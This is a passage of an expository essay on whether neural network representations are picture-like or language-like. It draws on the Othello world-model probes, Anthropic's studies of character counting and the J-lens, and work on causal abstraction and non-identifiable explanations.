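Let *x* be the list of inputs, *W*₁ the weights into a layer, and *W*₂ the weights out of it. The layer passes on *W*₂σ(*W*₁*x*). Now let *P* be a table that puts the layer's units in a different order, and *P*ᵀ the table that puts them back. Then

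*W*₂σ(*W*₁*x*) = *W*₂*P*ᵀσ(*PW*₁*x*)

This is true because σ treats each unit separately, so reordering the units before applying σ has the same effect as reordering them afterwards, and *P*ᵀ then undoes *P*. Here is an invented layer with three units:

| | Activations | Weights to the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 1, 2, 3 | 3, −1, 2 | 3 − 2 + 6 = 7 |
| New order | 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, −1 | 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 |

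A layer of 512 units has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ possible orders, and the network gives the same answers with any of them.

The activations of a 64-unit layer can be drawn as an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares. If the drawing shows an H, reordering the units would scatter it without changing what the network does. The layer might also represent an H that the drawing doesn't show. The No Seeum objection therefore fails for an ordinary layer, even when the inspector has full access to the network.

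Where no σ comes between two sets of weights, the network's designer has even more freedom. For any table *A* that has an inverse, *W*₂*W*₁*x* equals (*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁)*x*. This change can squash a circle in state space into a long ellipse. The ellipse still has a hole, but the distances between points change while the network's outputs stay the same. So one can learn little from distances in state space without also examining the weights applied to those states.

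### Layers with a grid in their design

Convolutional layers, which are common in networks for processing images, do have a layout that matters. Their units form a grid, and each unit receives input only from a small patch of the grid before it. Every position uses the same weights:

*y*(*r*, *c*) = σ(Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) × *x*(*r* + *a*, *c* + *b*))

Here *r* and *c* are the row and column, and *a* and *b* are small offsets, such as one cell up or one cell to the right.

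Suitable weights make a unit respond when a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both lit. Applied across the eight-by-eight H from earlier, these weights produce responses in ten places, all in the crossbar. Rearranging the columns into the order 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7 puts the two uprights side by side and raises the number of responses to sixteen. An ordinary layer could compensate by reordering its weights, but a convolutional layer can't, because it uses one set of weights for the whole grid.

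The wiring determines which units are neighbours, wherever they are in the computer's memory, just as private lines do for the parents in the telephone chain. This is a real example of the option Pylyshyn's dilemma leaves out.

But people know about the grid because they designed it or traced the connections, not because they saw it in the activations. The design also doesn't guarantee that the whole network uses pictures. Many image networks eventually average over all positions, which discards the layout, and what remains might work more like a label.

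### Othello

Most language models have no grid in their design, so researchers have to find out whether training produced something like one. The best-known attempt uses Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. When a player places a disc, any of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs change colour.

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small version of GPT on lists of Othello moves, such as A4. Its only task was to predict a legal next move. They gave it no rules and no description of the board. Its output could be any of 60 moves, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game.

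To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used probes, small models trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Linear probes were poor at predicting whether a square was black, white or empty, but nonlinear probes, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were good at it. The network therefore seemed to store the board in a form that required nonlinear computation to decode well.

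Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this was wrong. They reused the network weights from the earlier study but labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes could read the board well.

A little algebra explains why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* separately. A linear probe for colour would have to compute *am* + *bt* + *d*, with a positive result for black discs and a negative result for white ones:

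- Black discs require *a* + *b* + *d* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *d* > 0. Adding these gives *d* > 0.
- White discs require *a* − *b* + *d* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *d* < 0. Adding these gives *d* < 0.

No value of *d* satisfies both, so no linear probe can work. A nonlinear probe can multiply *m* by *t*. A probe for "mine" needs only *m*.

The medium and the researchers' access to it were the same in both studies. Li and colleagues already had every weight and activation, but they described the board in terms that didn't match how the network represented it. Ignorance of the hardware played no part in this mismatch, which illustrates Block's point about representational systems.

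A probe's success shows only that the information is there, so both groups also intervened on the network. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. Nanda and colleagues did this with vector addition. To change the disc on one square, they replaced the list of activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" for that square and α sets the size of the change. These results are good evidence that later parts of the network use the information.

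The finding extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 percent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and they report that the models learned very similar board features. They conclude that the models learn the board's layout.

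But a layout can be represented as a picture or as a list. The network has something that stands for each square, so it satisfies Kosslyn's condition that parts stand for parts. The probes don't show that it satisfies his condition about distances because, like the brain-scan decoders, they don't depend on which places are neighbours. The network could have a list of 64 separate entries and a long set of rules, such as "C4 is a legal move if D4 is yours and E4 is mine".

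One way to test this would be to check whether *v*(D4) − *v*(C4) is about the same as *v*(G7) − *v*(F7). If it were, the network would have something like a general direction for "one square to the right". If later layers also used that direction to find legal moves anywhere on the board, there would be a good case for a functional space. Being able to change each disc separately doesn't establish that the network has such a space.

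### Counting the characters in a line

A clearer example of a network that uses spatial relations comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed maximum width.

The model receives text only as a number for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and these numbers don't encode the token's length. Yet it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. In one example, lines had at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", had used 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters with its space and full stop, so the model started a new line. When the atomic number was 50 instead, the model wrote "tin" on the same line.

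Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95 percent of the variation among them. The model doesn't store the count as a single number that grows with the line, even though a linear probe, which they tried first, accounted for 98.5 percent of the variation in the count. The probe succeeds because the curve advances steadily in one direction, but it misses the twists.

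The twists matter because the model compares the count with the line width using attention heads, parts of the network that compare information from different places in the text. An attention head does this by transforming two lists of numbers, multiplying them item by item, and adding up the results. If the count and the width were each a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would not distinguish a count of 48 on a 50-character line from a count of 40 on a 60-character line. Both products are 2,400, but the first line has 2 characters left and the second has 20.

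Points on a circle work better. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees, so a count of 48 is at 96 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. A head that turns the count by 4 degrees lines the two up, so their product is the cosine of 0 degrees, or 1. With a count of 40 and a width of 60, the turn leaves a gap of 36 degrees, and the product falls to about 0.81. Extra dimensions allow a more tightly curved path, so the product can fall faster.

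Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the directions for character count and line width into alignment. Before the rotation, the directions for a count and the matching width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After one head's transformation, they line up almost perfectly when the count is slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer shows almost no such pattern. The output of a single aligning head doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together cover the whole range.

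The model's errors also fit this account. Some of the heads that find the start of a line also respond to "@@", a marker in files that record code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect. The few that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code or used to separate pieces of text. Someone who knew only that the model could count characters would have had no reason to expect this error.

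The researchers changed the count directly by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. The model then broke lines as if they were longer or shorter than they were. Changing the activation in only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to produce this effect.

This is better evidence for a functional space than the Othello probes provide. Neighbouring counts have similar activations, and an identifiable part of the network uses the distances between them. But the curve preserves only short distances, like the grid cells' torus, so it isn't a scale model of the line. As two counts get further apart, the similarity between their activations falls below zero, rises above it again, and continues to oscillate. The curve also has no parts that stand for parts of the line, so it is more like the fly's compass needle than a picture. By Block's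 looser definition, it is arguably iconic.

The curve can also be described as a set of ten overlapping labels. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features, each of which responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Two or three are active at once, and together the ten reconstruct the whole curve quite accurately. Gurnee and colleagues treat the labels and the curve as two views of the same thing, but prefer the curve for explaining this task because the labels break a simple rotation into many small interactions. They still needed the labels to find the curve. They had first tried probes and direct changes to the activations, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the line width and the current position.

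*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports limits to the simplest version of the curve, an idealised helix. Removing the helix from layer 5 of a language model had little effect on line breaking in range, although errors increased as the lines got wider. Over counts from 20 to 300, the helix accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in the model's activity. Training the model on the task raised this only to 19 percent but cut the average error to 4.6 characters. Training it to match the helix left an error of 7.3, and training it to match an evenly spaced line left 8.4. The curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku has six dimensions and resembles a helix in only three of them, so these results don't contradict Gurnee and colleagues. But they suggest that a model can get better at counting without its activity becoming much more like an idealised helix.

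### Activity that researchers can read out in words

If the count is a curve, descriptionalists might look elsewhere in the network for something more like language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), published by Anthropic in July, describes a way to read a model's internal activity as a list of words. "Global workspace" refers to the theory that information becomes conscious in people when many parts of the brain can use it. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

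The method measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the last layer, now and later in the text. This gives a table called a Jacobian. They average it over a thousand pieces of text:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*, and then by the weights that the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activity generally disposes the model to say, even if it doesn't say them on this occasion. The paper calls this method the J-lens.

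For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens, although neither the text nor the answer contained it. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacing the unstated step produced the answer that matched the replacement 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

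These activations therefore stand for something and the model uses them, but it doesn't follow that they are sentence-like. The J-lens only assigns a score to each token, so its output would be words whatever format the activations had. The printer that turned the H into BBB~~BBB had the same limitation.

The lists also lack sentence structure, so one that contains "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests that the model may combine concepts in ways the J-lens can't detect. The J-lens does provide some evidence for one of the properties Mandelbaum lists for languages of thought, separate parts that the system can use in many inferences. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent, as one would expect if different processes used the same symbol. But in a wider set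 of examples, such replacements worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. None of this shows that the model's representations have a subject and a predicate, or operators such as "not".

Another experiment bears on whether the activity is digital. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In the early layers, the model's activity also changed gradually. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it stayed close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Small differences then mattered much less, as with letters of the alphabet. But Sober's newspaper photograph is also digital, so being digital isn't enough to make the format linguistic.

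The most useful result for the question of format concerns the character count again. The researchers gave the model passages with fixed line widths and asked it to do different things with them. They also changed every count in the forties to the matching number in the sixties, but only along the directions that the J-lens picks out. In one passage, this happened:

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Effect of the change |
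|---|---|---|
| Continue the text, breaking lines | None | The line break stayed in the same place |
| Say how many characters a line has | In 20 places | The answer changed from 46 to 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | In more than 20 places | The answer changed from F to S |

Eleven passages produced much the same pattern. All of these tasks require the count, but the model uses a word-like version only when it has to report the count or reason about it. If Sonnet 4.5 breaks lines in roughly the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does, then one network can hold the same content as a point on a curve for one mechanism and as something closer to a number word for another, and the count would have no single format.

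Most of the model's activity is outside what the J-lens picks out. The researchers define J-space as the patterns that a small number of J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, can produce. It never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in activity. A commenter on *a global workspace in language models* points out that J-space isn't a space in the usual mathematical sense. Adding two patterns that use 25 directions each can give a pattern that needs 50, which would be outside J-space. So distances and paths in J-space don't have the straightforward meaning they have on a grid.

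The paper suggests that language models may favour word-like representations because they can act only by producing tokens. It predicts that models that can also generate images might develop a visual part to their workspace. The prediction is sensible, but detecting such a part would require another method, since the J-lens's output is limited to words.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective), where he describes J-space as an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. That complaint doesn't affect the results about counting. But he also warns that experiments on language models are very hard to control and that researchers easily read too much into them. This warning applies to claims about format too.

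### Several explanations of one network

Each of these studies argues for one account of what a network is doing. Other researchers have asked whether complete access to the network can ever rule out every account but one.

The usual method of comparing a network with an algorithm is causal abstraction. Researchers propose an algorithm and an alignment map, which is a rule that matches patterns of activity in the network to the algorithm's variables. They then change the activity that corresponds to one variable and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

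Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Passing a test that allows such maps therefore gives no information about the network.

For example, suppose a network takes two numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs whether their sum is even. It does this by adding the numbers and checking the total, but someone claims that it starts by working out whether the first number is odd. If each of the 100 possible inputs produces a different pattern of activity, the claimant can make a table matching each pattern to the numbers that produced it, and use it to interpret the pattern for 3 and 4 as "first number odd, second number 4".

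To test the claim, a researcher changes "odd" to "even" and uses the table to convert this back into activity, which gives the pattern for 2 and 4. The network then outputs that the sum is even, as the claim predicts. Every test of this sort will succeed, because the table only replaces the activity from one ordinary run of the network with the activity from another. The step that the claim attributes to the network is in the table. Anderson's mimic similarly contained the original format in its translations.

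Limiting the map doesn't always leave one explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which take combinations of true and false values and return true or false. The networks were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that could each reproduce a network's behaviour, and several interpretations of the same circuit. Several algorithms could also pass the causal tests for one network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

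An invented network with two units shows how two algorithms can both pass. Its task is to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Unit 1 adds the inputs. Unit 2 adds them, subtracts 1, and replaces negative results with zero. The output is unit 1 minus twice unit 2, and a value above 0.5 counts as yes.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
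| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Both on | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

One explanation is that unit 1 counts the inputs that are on and the network subtracts 2 when both are on. Another is that unit 1 means "or", unit 2 means "and", and the network's answer is yes when "or" is true and "and" is false. If someone copies the value of either unit from one run into another, both explanations still correctly predict the network's answer. For example, with a 2 in unit 1 and a 0 in unit 2, the output is 2, which means yes, and the second explanation also predicts yes because "or" is true and "and" is false.

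The two explanations attribute different formats to the same unit, a count in one and the value of a logical operator in the other. Block and Mandelbaum have a similar disagreement over whether a visual system needs a symbol for "or". In this network, the count would be favoured if another part responded differently to outputs of 1 and 2. If everything responds only to yes or no, there seems to be no further fact about which explanation is right.

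### Using the network's own readers

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks store information. They see no principled way to trade off a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Part of the answer may be to limit the map to what the network itself can do. Linear probes fit this limit because each unit starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear probe can read a fact, a unit in the next layer could too. If only a large nonlinear probe can read the fact, the network would need extra steps before it could use it. Nanda and colleagues' result was therefore an improvement, even though the earlier nonlinear probes worked, because "mine" and "yours" are in a form that the network can use immediately.

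But restricting probes to linear ones isn't enough. A linear probe can memorise arbitrary labels if the layer has more units than the probe has training examples, so researchers have to test it on new examples. The line-breaking study also shows that an accurate linear probe can give the wrong impression of the format. And a linear map can add something of its own. *Verbalizable Representations* compares the J-lens with an older method, the tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final predictions. On a question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. The tuned lens had learned to predict the answer from early signs, so it hid the intermediate steps.

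A better approach is to find a part of the network that reads the representation and see what it does. The attention head's own weights compare the character count with the line width, so Gurnee and colleagues didn't have to choose a map for the comparison. This rules out many of the maps that Sutter and colleagues worry about. It doesn't matter that a complicated table can translate the model's activity into anything if no part of the model does that translation.

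Interventions can also show which part of a representation a particular reader uses. In *Verbalizable Representations*, the researchers built probes for unspoken steps such as "China" and split each probe into a part inside J-space and a remainder outside it. The part inside accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variation, but replacing it changed the model's answer as expected in 61 percent of trials. Replacing the remainder worked in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when the researchers prevented it from affecting J-space. Someone who inferred the format from the whole probe would therefore be describing mostly activity that the process producing the answer doesn't directly use.

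Such tests have their own weaknesses. An intervention can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and its behavior in that state may be a poor guide to its usual behavior. In the two-unit network, for example, no input produces a 2 in unit 1 and a 0 in unit 2. A network may also have a second route to the same answer, so removing one representation might have no effect even if the network normally uses it. That could explain why removing the helix made so little difference. Researchers can reduce these problems by making small changes, checking for other routes, and predicting errors such as the one with "@@".

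Researchers could apply the same methods to the letters task that McCarty and Morales gave to language models. They would first need an open-weight model that can do the task reliably. They could then look for activity that tracks where the J is relative to the D, move the J to the top of the D by changing only this activity, and see whether the model stops calling the result an umbrella. If the same change moved any letter upwards, and later layers responded to the letter's new neighbours, this would be good evidence that the model uses a functional space. If every letter and position needed a separate change, a list would explain the results at least as well.
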